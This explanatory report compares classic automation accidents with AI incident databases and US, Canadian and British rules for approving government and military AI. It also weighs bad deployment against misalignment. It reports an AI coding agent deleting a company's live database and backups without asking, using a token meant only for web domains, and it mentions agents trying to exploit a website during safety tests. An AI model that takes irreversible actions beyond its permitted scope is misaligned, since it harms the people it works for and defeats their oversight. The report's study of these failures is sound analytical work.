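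According to the Royal Commission text in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the government expected Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the proposal passed through Cabinet very quickly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that such proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and that departments document the basis for the savings they expect. It also recommended that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions.

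Australia's Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. The New Daily (2023) reported that by then the scheme had wrongfully taken more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the next year. Inquiries into individual officials took much longer. In March 2026, the national anti-corruption commission published its report on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it (NACC, 2026).

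### What the five cases have in common

| System | Evidence behind its use | Pressure | Missed warning | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Manufacturer's analysis, which left out software errors | Unclear | Earlier overdoses | Six massive overdoses, some fatal |
| Patriot | Design suited to heavy missile attack | Missile threat, possibly chemical | Poor identification in exercises | Three aircrew killed |
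| Knight Capital's router | Internal review that did not consider a router malfunction | Fixed launch date | 97 emails that morning | Over $460 million lost |
| 737 MAX | Certification largely delegated to Boeing | Competition and training costs | Simulator test, then the first crash | 346 passengers and crew killed |
| Robodebt | Projected savings, despite contrary legal advice | Government budget | Legal advice in 2014, public criticism in 2016 | Over A$750 million wrongly taken from 381,000 people |

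In several cases, organisations dropped a safeguard they had used before. AECL removed hardware interlocks, and the Australian government removed checks by officials. Boeing's earlier version of MCAS, on a military tanker, used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the controls. The airliner's version had none of these protections.

Some accidents happened because people assumed that a component that had worked in one system would work in another. The Therac-20, an earlier model, had the same timing error as the Therac-25, but its interlocks prevented overdoses by blowing fuses. Years of safe use therefore showed only that the software was safe when combined with the interlocks. An AI developer could make the same mistake by removing human review after a model has worked well with it.

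The organisation that wanted to use or sell the system often also judged its safety. This is clearest at Boeing, but AECL and Knight also relied on their own reviews. There is a good reason to delegate safety reviews to the manufacturer, which usually understands its product best. But the FAA's representatives at Boeing were company employees, and 39% of those who responded to a 2016 company survey said they perceived "undue pressure".

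The people expected to catch errors often lacked the information to do so. Therac-25 operators saw codes they could not interpret, and 737 MAX pilots did not know about MCAS. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same plane had the same fault on another flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. But the captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned of it.

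After the first failures, organisations often chose an explanation that let them carry on. AECL blamed a switch, and Knight treated its 2011 loss as a problem with test data. This resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA, although AECL at first denied that its machine could have caused the injuries. Such explanations are tempting because they are sometimes right, and because stopping a useful machine after every unexplained event would also do harm.

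Better programming would not have been enough to prevent these accidents. Leveson and Turner found that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, meaning what engineers ask the software to do, rather than from coding errors. The Therac-25 and Knight's defective old code are exceptions. MCAS and Robodebt are closer to the usual pattern, because a tester who checked only that they followed their specifications could have approved both.

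### The systems that did not fail

These similarities do not show how dangerous each practice is, because investigators study systems that failed. Suppose that 1,000 organisations automate a critical job, and 800 of them reuse old software. Ten have a serious accident, including eight of the 800, so the accident rate is 1% with or without reuse. Reused software would still appear in 80% of the accident reports, and someone who read only those reports might conclude that reuse is dangerous.

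Warnings raise the same problem. The House committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. An investigator with that many pages about almost any aircraft could probably find an engineer worrying about something that never went wrong. The simulator result is stronger evidence than a typical email raising a concern, because it measured the reaction that Boeing's design depended on. But a fair test of Boeing's judgement would also count the warnings that the company investigated and correctly dismissed.

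Comparisons within a case avoid some of this bias. The two Therac models shared a software error, but only the one without interlocks overdosed patients. Knight's servers ran in the same market on the same morning, and at first only the one without the new code failed. Both comparisons are good evidence that the missing interlocks and code mattered. Comparing the 737 with the tanker that had a safer version of MCAS gives weaker evidence, because the two aircraft also differed in design, crews and use.

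Airline safety gives a broader comparison, because researchers can count safe flights as well as crashes. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimated the worldwide risk of death on commercial flights at one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977. By 2018–2022, it was one per 13.7 million, about 39 times lower, even though this period includes both 737 MAX crashes. Over the same decades, airlines automated much more of the work of flying.

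This is strong evidence against the idea that giving machines critical jobs generally makes those jobs more dangerous. It does not show how much of the improvement came from automation, because engines, weather forecasts and pilot training also got better, and investigators learned from earlier crashes. Aviation is also a favourable example, since few industries are regulated as strictly or investigate their accidents as thoroughly. Even in aviation, Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations, which the House committee's staff took as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

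### How much carries over to AI?

None of the five systems had goals of its own. Four malfunctioned without being misaligned, like the first grid operator's system, and the fifth, Robodebt, applied the calculation its owners had chosen. A bad deployment decision can therefore cause serious harm without misalignment.

The cases are mainly evidence against the belief that a system without bad goals is safe to deploy. They don't show whether misalignment or bad deployment is the greater danger. A radiation machine cannot develop a hidden goal, so a history of such machines would contain no misalignment accidents even if misalignment turned out to be the main danger from AI. Someone could accept every finding in these inquiries and still think misaligned goals account for most of the risk.

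Organisational failures probably carry over to AI better than technical ones. A company can ignore warnings or skip a test to meet a deadline whatever kind of software it uses. AI could make some technical failures less likely. A capable AI system running Knight's router might have noticed that it was repeatedly filling the same orders. But engineers could eventually trace Knight's loss to a few pieces of code. It can be much harder to explain why an AI model acted as it did, as Anthropic's changing account of its hacking incidents showed, and it is hard to trust a fix without being sure of the cause.

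All five accidents also fell far short of a catastrophe, partly because each system could harm only a limited number of people before somebody stopped it. There were eleven Therac-25s, each treating one patient at a time. A faulty sensor could bring down one 737 MAX but not the whole fleet at once. Knight's router was much faster, but the firm's staff could still disconnect it. Robodebt reached hundreds of thousands of people, though the government could at least repay the money.

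People were also still able to stop using these systems, and eventually did. This is some evidence against threat models in which an organisation tolerates obvious, severe harm for years. Robodebt weakens that evidence, because the government continued the scheme for about three years after public criticism became intense. Its victims were welfare recipients, who had little power to make the government stop. Airlines and foreign regulators could put more pressure on Boeing, but its aircraft still stayed in service for the 132 days between the two crashes.

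These corrections, like the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, followed failures small enough to leave time to change course. Nuclear false alarms come closer than any of the five cases to a first failure that would leave no time for correction. None of the five cases became a catastrophe, perhaps more because the machines could do only limited damage than because the organisations running them were careful.

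Correcting specific errors can leave the broader problem in place. AECL removed particular errors from the Therac-25, but thirty years after the accidents, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that many engineers still had too much confidence in software. Where they did use hardware backups, software often controlled those too.

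## What do AI incident databases show about causes?

Databases of AI incidents cover far more cases than the inquiries into past automation accidents, but the evidence for most of these cases is a few news stories. Counts of causes in the databases are a poor guide to whether bad deployment or misalignment is the greater danger, partly because of how cases get into them and partly because of what the coders record.

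### How cases get in

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, maintains the AI Incident Database, which collects cases in which a deployed AI system reportedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, typically a news story. Editors approve it and decide by hand which incident it belongs to, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025), which used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from the database. By mid-November 2026, its numbering had reached Incident 1828, in which AI agents tried to exploit Epoch AI's website during another company's safety tests. Epoch AI did not name the models because it had not verified which ones were involved.

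The database's contents depend heavily on where its editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, one of the editors, had noticed reports of faked videos around an election there and then searched back through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

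The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated collection called the AI Incidents Monitor. It draws on news articles from a commercial service, and an AI program writes an explanation of how each event fits the monitor's categories. In November 2026 it listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't. One entry, for example, covers the development and funding of AI-enabled weapons. Because the monitor's total includes hazards, it can't be compared directly with the AI Incident Database's.

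A third collection, the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it had covered 1,600 of them. Because the tracker adds no new cases, a pattern found in both collections counts as only one piece of evidence.

### What the coders record

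The tracker's causal codes record whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of the incidents were intentional and only 2% happened before deployment. The largest group involves malicious people, mostly committing fraud, and the AI systems are most often used to make deepfake videos. A typical incident therefore involves a person committing fraud with a tool that works well, which is quite unlike the case of either of the two grid operators.

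These deliberate harms also affect the trends. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness falling every year since 2021. That share could fall even if such failures became more common. If there were 40 reliability failures among 100 incidents one year and 60 among 240 the next, their share would drop from 40% to 25% even though their number rose by half. Reported incidents involving video, voice and image generators have increased dramatically since 2022 and now make up around half the total, so something like this may well have happened.

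The causal codes are also too coarse to separate bad deployment from misalignment. A coder could blame the first grid operator's blackout on the AI system, which misread the sensors, or on the humans who removed the veto. The "other" category covers interactions between the two, but it wouldn't record what either had done wrong. The code for intent doesn't separate them either, because MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines an intentional cause as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which could apply to a person committing fraud or to an AI system with a hidden goal.

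Some incidents in the AI Incident Database also have codes from the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme, which covers a system's purpose, the technology it used and how it failed technically. These codes are closer to what an engineer would call a cause. But neither this scheme nor MIT's causal codes record what evidence the organisation had when it deployed the system, and that evidence determines whether the decision was inappropriate. Coverage has also been patchy. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), only 214 incidents then had codes from another scheme, which classifies harms.

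The MIT researchers have started checking how well language models do this work. In a pilot study, two people with backgrounds in AI research classified 10 incidents separately and then agreed on joint answers. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) gives their initial agreement on severity as 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On causes, all eight language models matched the joint answers more often than the two people originally matched each other. This is an encouraging sign of consistency, but the people were told to use only the reports that the models also read, so if a news story gave the wrong cause, the people and the models could all agree on it.

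MIT's best-known collection, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), compiles descriptions of risks from existing classifications rather than counting incidents. By the March 2026 version, it had 1,725 risks from 74 documents, of which 1,480 could be coded by cause. The documents attributed 42% of the coded risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, with the rest unclear or due to both. They attributed 35% to intentional causes and 35% to unintentional ones, and described 62% as arising after deployment.

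The first of these figures means that 42% of the descriptions name an AI system as the cause, not that AI causes 42% of the risk. Ten documents that repeat the same worry can add ten entries, and Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk was, so the percentages don't measure how much of the risk comes from each cause.

### Does misalignment cause 83% of workplace incidents?

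*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AI Incident Database, attributes 83% of workplace incidents to misalignment and traces 74% of the misaligned tasks to developers. But the paper uses "misalignment" in an unusual sense, to mean that a system does a task with traits that differ from those workers would have preferred.

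The researchers surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about 171 tasks, such as analysing legal research. For each task, people rated which of two opposite traits an AI system should have, for example whether it should be imaginative or practical. The researchers then used a language model to narrow down the incidents:

| Step | Incidents remaining |
|---|---|
| All incidents up to November 2025 | 1,256 |
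| Happened at work | 286 |
| Involved a task from the survey | 214 |
| Attributed to a mismatch in traits | 179 |

The 83% is 179 of the 214 workplace incidents that involved at least one surveyed task. The other 72 workplace incidents involved none, so nobody knows how many of them would have counted. The 179 are 63% of all 286 workplace incidents.

In the last step, the model was asked whether each incident would still have happened with a different kind of system. For example, if lawyers wanted a practical system and the news reports described an imaginative one, the question was whether the incident would still have happened with a practical one. Two researchers checked the model's answers on 100 incidents and largely agreed with them.

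However, some of the traits are close to saying that the system did its task correctly. In 59% of the mismatched tasks, the system was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". Asking whether an incident would have happened if the AI had been precise is nearly the same as asking whether it would have happened without the mistake. The answer will almost always be no, and that doesn't explain why the system made the mistake.

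The 83% also mixes very different cases. A South African legal team filed court papers citing cases that an AI tool had invented. On the definitions used for the grid operators, this was most likely a malfunction without misalignment. Amazon's automated system for managing its Flex delivery drivers dismissed people largely on punctuality and made little allowance for traffic or weather. An engineer told reporters that people inside Amazon considered the programme a great success. If so, this case is closer to Robodebt than to a malfunction. Neither case involved a hidden goal, as far as the study shows, but the researchers were not looking for one.

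To get the 74% figure, De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues checked whether the surveyed developers had wanted the trait that workers did not in each mismatched task. If they had, the researchers attributed the mismatch to developers. But the surveyed developers had not built the systems in the incidents. The survey is decent evidence that developers care more than workers about speed, but it doesn't show that this preference shaped any particular product. The paper also reports the share of task mismatches attributed to developers as 73.6%, but its own counts, 293 of 378, give 77.5%.

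Still, the study suggests that many organisations are using AI systems that don't suit the job, and that asking the workers first might have revealed this. It is rarely clear from news reports whether those organisations had tested their systems.

### A deleted database

Classifying even one incident properly takes more information than incident databases usually hold. On April 24, 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The next day Crane, the company's founder, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, an account of the incident.

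The agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when its login details failed to match. Without asking, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database. According to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), the agent used an access token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Railway also kept the backups on that volume, so they were lost too. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the disruption lasted 30 hours and that the data has since been restored.

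The deployment decision was fairly clearly a cause here, because the harm would not have happened with reasonable limits. A token that worked only for web domains would have prevented the loss, and a recent backup stored elsewhere would have reduced it to a nuisance. Separate backups are an old and cheap precaution, and Railway's documentation mentioned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS was probably negligent rather than reckless, since Crane wrote that the company would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do.

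Misalignment is a possible second cause, but it is harder to establish. If the agent believed it was deleting a test volume, it made a factual mistake, although a careful agent would have checked before doing something irreversible. If it knew the volume might be live and deleted it anyway, its behaviour looks more like the recklessness that Anthropic found in its own models. The agent's written "confession" isn't enough to establish which happened, just as the models' own accounts weren't enough in Anthropic's hacking incidents. Investigators would need the agent's full logs, and preferably re-runs with clearer evidence that the volume was live.

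*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to organise such an investigation. It divides causes into three types, and one can lead to another. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors belong to the particular use, such as an unclear task or more access than the task needs. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. In the PocketOS case, the overly powerful token was a contextual factor and the choice to delete the volume was a cognitive error. Any system factor would be something in the agent's training or instructions that made it delete things without asking.

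Separating causes by type is more useful than applying a single label because each type suggests a different repair. But Ezell and colleagues' scheme gives less prominence to the organisation's own decisions than the aviation scheme they describe, which has separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision. An investigator using their scheme would record that the agent had too much access, but might not ask who had approved that access or what they had checked.

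Accounts of the same deletion describe its cause differently. The AI-written explanation in the OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), stresses the agent's "autonomous decision". The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the loss partly to the decision to give an agent access to live systems. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. All three could be right, but a count of causes would depend on which account was used. Reports can also get basic facts wrong, as when a news report in the AI Incident Database dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday.

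### A false gun alert

On October 20, 2025, a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a 16-year-old student's crisp packet for a gun as the student waited outside after football practice. Omnilert, the company behind the system, said its reviewers had looked at the image and passed it to the school district's safety team. That team found no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the principal, who did not know about the cancellation, contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed officers then handcuffed and searched the student. The principal described this sequence in a letter to families.

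The detector had no aim beyond the intended one of spotting guns, and it mistook a crisp packet for a gun. A detector with exactly the intended tendencies could still make that error, so misalignment was not a cause.

Better testing of the gun detector might have helped, but no detector will be perfect. Very few students carry guns, and cameras see thousands of other objects every day, so even an accurate detector may produce mostly false alarms. A school using one should therefore expect to cancel more alerts than it acts on. At Kenwood, the cancellation was correct but did not stop the police response. A single false-alarm drill would probably have shown the district whether a cancellation reached everyone who had seen the alert. Such a check would have prevented the harm, which makes this a bad deployment decision.

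The principal made a mistake, but a principal who believes someone at school may be armed has good reason to call for help at once. The district had put the principal in a position where calling for help was dangerous.

Omnilert acknowledged the false positive but said the process had worked as intended. That claim is defensible if the process ended when the alert reached the safety team. Someone coding the incident from Omnilert's statement might blame the people at the school, while someone working from a headline about the crisp packet would probably blame the AI.

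### From incidents to catastrophes

Even if experts classified every incident in the databases this carefully and found that bad deployment decisions caused 99% of them and misalignment 1%, it wouldn't follow that bad deployment accounts for 99% of catastrophic risk.

A cause's share of incidents may differ greatly from its share of catastrophic risk, mainly because some kinds of incident may be much more likely than others to become catastrophes. Suppose 990 of 1,000 incidents come from bad deployment and 10 from misalignment. If one in 100,000 deployment incidents and one in 100 misalignment incidents would grow into a catastrophe, the expected numbers of catastrophes are 0.0099 and 0.1. Misalignment would then account for about 91% of the catastrophic risk despite causing 1% of the incidents. If both kinds were equally likely to escalate, misalignment's share of the risk would be 1%.

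The databases can't show which of these is closer to the truth, because they contain no catastrophes, although some of the incidents were deadly. By the rule of three, finding no catastrophe among about 1,800 incidents would show only that no more than roughly one in 600 incidents escalates to catastrophe, even if the sample were fair.

The incidents in these databases aren't a fair sample of AI failures. Journalists write about harms that are visible and surprising, and De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database mostly captures newsworthy harms, with a focus on the United States. A hospital or bank that quietly fixes a dangerous error has little reason to publicise it. The databases will also miss a system with a hidden goal for as long as it behaves well. Nobody would have filed a report about the second grid operator's system during its first year. The bias hides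 bad deployment decisions too, since the databases would have missed the first operator's untested system until the ice storm.

The databases also don't count the times when nothing went wrong. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate incidents per unit of use, much as road safety researchers count deaths per mile driven. They combined the AI Incident Database with lawsuits and with OpenAI's and Anthropic's own disclosures, and compared the result with a measure of use that included active users and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew to about 3.8 times their original level and use grew to about 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80%.

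The fall in incidents per use is some evidence that AI is becoming safer, and Trout and colleagues still found it in nearly every version of their analysis that left out one or two data sources. But they had only three yearly figures, and their measure of incidents mixed actual harms with attempts that companies had blocked. They also suspect that the AI Incident Database increasingly underreports incidents as AI becomes routine, which would lower the rate even if nothing had improved. Even if the rate is falling, they think the most severe incidents are becoming more serious because agents are gaining capabilities faster than reliability.

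### Better data

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and organisations using agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and share them with investigators. Public databases mostly lack such records because reporting is voluntary and the material can be sensitive. An investigator of the PocketOS deletion could at least use the agent's logs to see whether the agent had considered that the volume might be live.

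Records of near misses would help as well, because near misses are more common than accidents and may show how an accident would have unfolded. NASA has long run a confidential system for reporting them in aviation. Trout and colleagues want a similar voluntary system for AI, and mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. The European Union already requires some reports of serious incidents, but much of that information will go only to regulators.

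The most valuable addition for judging deployment decisions would be a record of what the organisation tested before deployment, who approved it, and which permissions the system had. As with the older accidents, researchers would also need the same information about similar systems that did not fail.

Incident reports cannot reveal a hidden goal that has not yet affected a system's behaviour. Evidence about such goals has to come from studying the systems themselves, including through experiments like Anthropic's re-runs, which companies can do before anything has gone wrong.

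## How do governments and armed forces buy and approve AI?

Outsiders can rarely find out what a private company tested before it deployed an AI system, or who approved it. Governments publish more because they have to account for what they buy. In the United States, civilian agencies are supposed to produce evidence of safety before an AI system does important work. The armed forces have some similar principles, but since January 2026 they have been under orders to put speed first.

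### Buying and approving a system in a civilian agency

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers how agencies use AI and contains most of the safety requirements. M-25-22 sets out how agencies should buy AI and, according to the law firm Hunton, complements M-25-21.

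Suppose a federal agency ran the first grid operator's network. It would have to start by deciding whether the switching system was "high-impact", meaning that its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights, safety or other listed interests. Critical infrastructure is one of those interests, and a system can be high-impact even if a person approves its decisions.

Before using a high-impact system, the agency must test it in a way that reflects what is likely to happen in real use. It must also write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. A named official then signs to accept the risk. While the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. If the system doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it.

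These rules would have required the grid operator to record what it had tested, but they set no minimum, so six weeks of testing in mild weather might have been enough. A good reviewer would have asked about winter. The official accepting the risk would have had to see that comment, but OMB gives the reviewer no power to block the system.

Agencies often can't inspect a model they have bought, so they may test it by sending it questions, or give the vendor some test data and get the results back. The second method relies on the vendor to test its own product. An agency has the most power to demand better evidence before it signs the contract, so it is important to learn lessons from earlier purchases. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that four agencies, including the Department of Defense,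 did not require their staff to collect such lessons.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the safety requirements for a particular system, but must state in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must also tell OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and renew the waiver every year. Some agencies are stricter, such as the National Archives, which allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

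This procedure is fairly demanding, but it puts the chief AI officer in an awkward position, because the official who can excuse a system from testing is also responsible for getting AI adopted. OMB expects the officer to "champion" the agency's AI goals. Small, short pilots don't need a waiver if the chief AI officer certifies them. This is a reasonable way to gather evidence, provided that the pilot ends or the agency does the full assessment before expanding it.

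### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the requirements into practice. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had finished, and had paused or dropped any use that fell short. Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 high-impact systems in use and stopped using four others. NASA said its only high-impact system had proper safeguards, although its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

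A few agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying their AI uses. The Department of Energy, for example, reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements for high-impact uses. This may have been correct, since a writing assistant is often harmless, but whether it was depends on what staff use Copilot for.

Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had used one to skip the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though it did not classify the tool as high-impact. An agency has little need for waivers if it can decide that a system is not high-impact.

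Departments vary in how often they class their systems as high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which reorganises the government's published data for 2025, lists 3,611 systems, of which 445 are high-impact. Veterans Affairs classed 215 of its 367 systems as high-impact, while the Department of Health and Human Services classed only 2 of its 447 that way. The departments do different work (Veterans Affairs runs hospitals), but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Veterans Affairs' high-impact systems include some that summarise clinical data and a voice assistant for call centres, according to GovExec (2026).

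The inventory also records what agencies reported about safeguards for the 445 high-impact systems:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 318 |

A blank answer doesn't mean that nobody tested the system. Many of the systems were not yet in use, and Veterans Affairs, which has almost half of them, added its answers in a later update. The table is better evidence about record-keeping than about testing. More than a year after OMB issued its rules, the public still could not learn from the combined inventory whether most high-impact systems had been tested.

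Canada gives the department that wants a system less say over its approval. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete a standard questionnaire, which assigns each system to one of four impact levels. A qualified expert has to review any system above the lowest level, and systems at the highest level also need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. A department could still understate a system's risks in its answers, and the directive covers only administrative decisions, such as those on visas or benefits.

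### The Pentagon's strategy

OMB's memorandum excludes AI in national security systems, so separate policies govern many of the government's most dangerous uses of AI. The most important recent one is *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026. (The administration began calling the Department of Defense the Department of War in 2025.) The strategy was one of three memoranda issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

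In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) sets out seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One would give leading AI models to three million civilian and military staff. Another would develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it). The department's AI office must report every month on how quickly the projects deploy their systems. It must also measure how much people use AI, and funding for each effort will depend largely on this usage and on AI's effect on missions.

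None of the measures named in the strategy counts errors or near misses, though a measure of mission impact might reflect some. Like other adoption targets, these measures reward deploying a system more than finding its faults.

The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. The under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, sets up the board and also receives the monthly reports on speed. As in the civilian agencies, someone responsible for adoption therefore holds the power to waive safeguards, but the strategy doesn't require the board to publish or explain its waivers.

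The department also wants to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. By the 3/p rule, a month of failure-free testing at 1,000 decisions a day rules out only failure rates above about one in 10,000. That is plenty for drafting letters but weak evidence for choosing targets. A newer model may also arrive soon after the testers finish.

The strategy's most quoted line is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Department of War never defines "alignment", which sounds like a reference to misaligned AI but might mean agreement between offices. Hegseth used nearly the same words in a speech that month, just after complaining about slow staffing and committee cycles, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). On either reading, the strategy asserts that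 slowness is the greater risk without comparing the two risks for any particular job.

The strategy still calls for testing, with continuous experiments in the field, more simulation, and criteria for "robust experimentation", and it leaves legal requirements in place. A good experiment can reveal faults that years of paperwork would miss. But if deployment itself becomes the experiment, the people relying on the system may be the first to discover a fault.

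### The case for moving fast

Supporters of the strategy argue that the United States could lose its military lead if it adopts AI more slowly than its adversaries. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* explains that officials now treat delay as a strategic risk that could leave forces less ready and less able to deter an attack. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), Michael has emphasised that the department has historically used too little AI.

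Slow procurement can also kill people. If a new system would shoot down more incoming missiles than the old one, every extra month of testing leaves soldiers with worse protection. A department that waited for proof of near-perfect reliability would often keep using a more dangerous system. The January strategy is right that the department's models shouldn't be years out of date just because the paperwork is slow.

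Some of the benefits are mundane. According to Fortune (2026), Michael said that AI could cut the work on a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. The department had to write about 1,400 such reports in 2020. If AI saved that much time on every report, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly 150 full-time staff. Actual savings would be smaller, since many reports presumably take less than 200 hours and somebody should check the AI's drafts.

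This example supports adopting AI quickly for paperwork, where a person can read the result before it matters. It doesn't show that armed forces should adopt agents in the kill chain as quickly. The strategy's main weakness is that it applies one attitude to risk across jobs with very different consequences, when the harm from delay has to be weighed against the harm from error for each job. Limited testing may be justified for a missile defence system that is needed tomorrow, but it is harder to justify for a targeting system meant for a war that the country can choose when to start.

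The department's earlier approach to safe AI, called Responsible AI, was meant to speed up adoption by giving people good reasons to trust the systems, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. Soldiers who have seen a system fail may refuse to use its replacement.

### Who checks military AI?

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and the next year set out six Responsible AI tenets, covering areas such as governance, testing and requirements. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". The tenets do not bind the department in the way a formal instruction does.

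The office that supports this work had funding approval for ten posts, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials thought the office was unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. The council that was supposed to coordinate Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter saying how often it should meet. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials at four military organisations said they had problems during the gap that collaboration could have helped with. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

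GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four respondents said no requirements for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four had not identified any operational risks. However, every respondent reported at least one step toward proper governance, and nine had at least begun to establish an oversight body.

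Officials knew of 378 AI projects in the department and thought the true number was probably higher, so GAO's survey of ten projects covered less than 3% of them. Four of the ten lacked matching requirements, but GAO did not choose the projects at random and warned against generalising from them. Even a random sample with the same result would have given a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74% for the share of all projects without matching requirements.

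The survey can still show that such gaps exist, and it suggests some reasons for them. One Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and one from the Air Force said vendors did not reveal enough about their models. But a project without matching requirements isn't necessarily untested. Some were at an early stage, and others may have had safety requirements under a different name. The staffing figure doesn't depend on a sample, because GAO was describing the whole office.

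The survey ended in August 2025, five months before Hegseth's strategy, so the strategy can't have caused these gaps, though it may have made them harder to close. The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by October 22.

The Pentagon's AI office had also stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary in August 2025, when the department moved it under research and engineering. Some analysts warned that this could sideline the office. Andrew Mapes, one of its senior officials, said the change had let it move much faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Both could be right, since the office could deliver AI faster while having less influence over safety.

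Britain's Ministry of Defence gives responsibility to senior officers for Responsible AI, who report publicly on their progress in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The officers are describing their own organisation, so the report does not replace an outside audit. Still, if an officer stops doing the job, it is easier to see who is responsible than when a council without a charter stops meeting.

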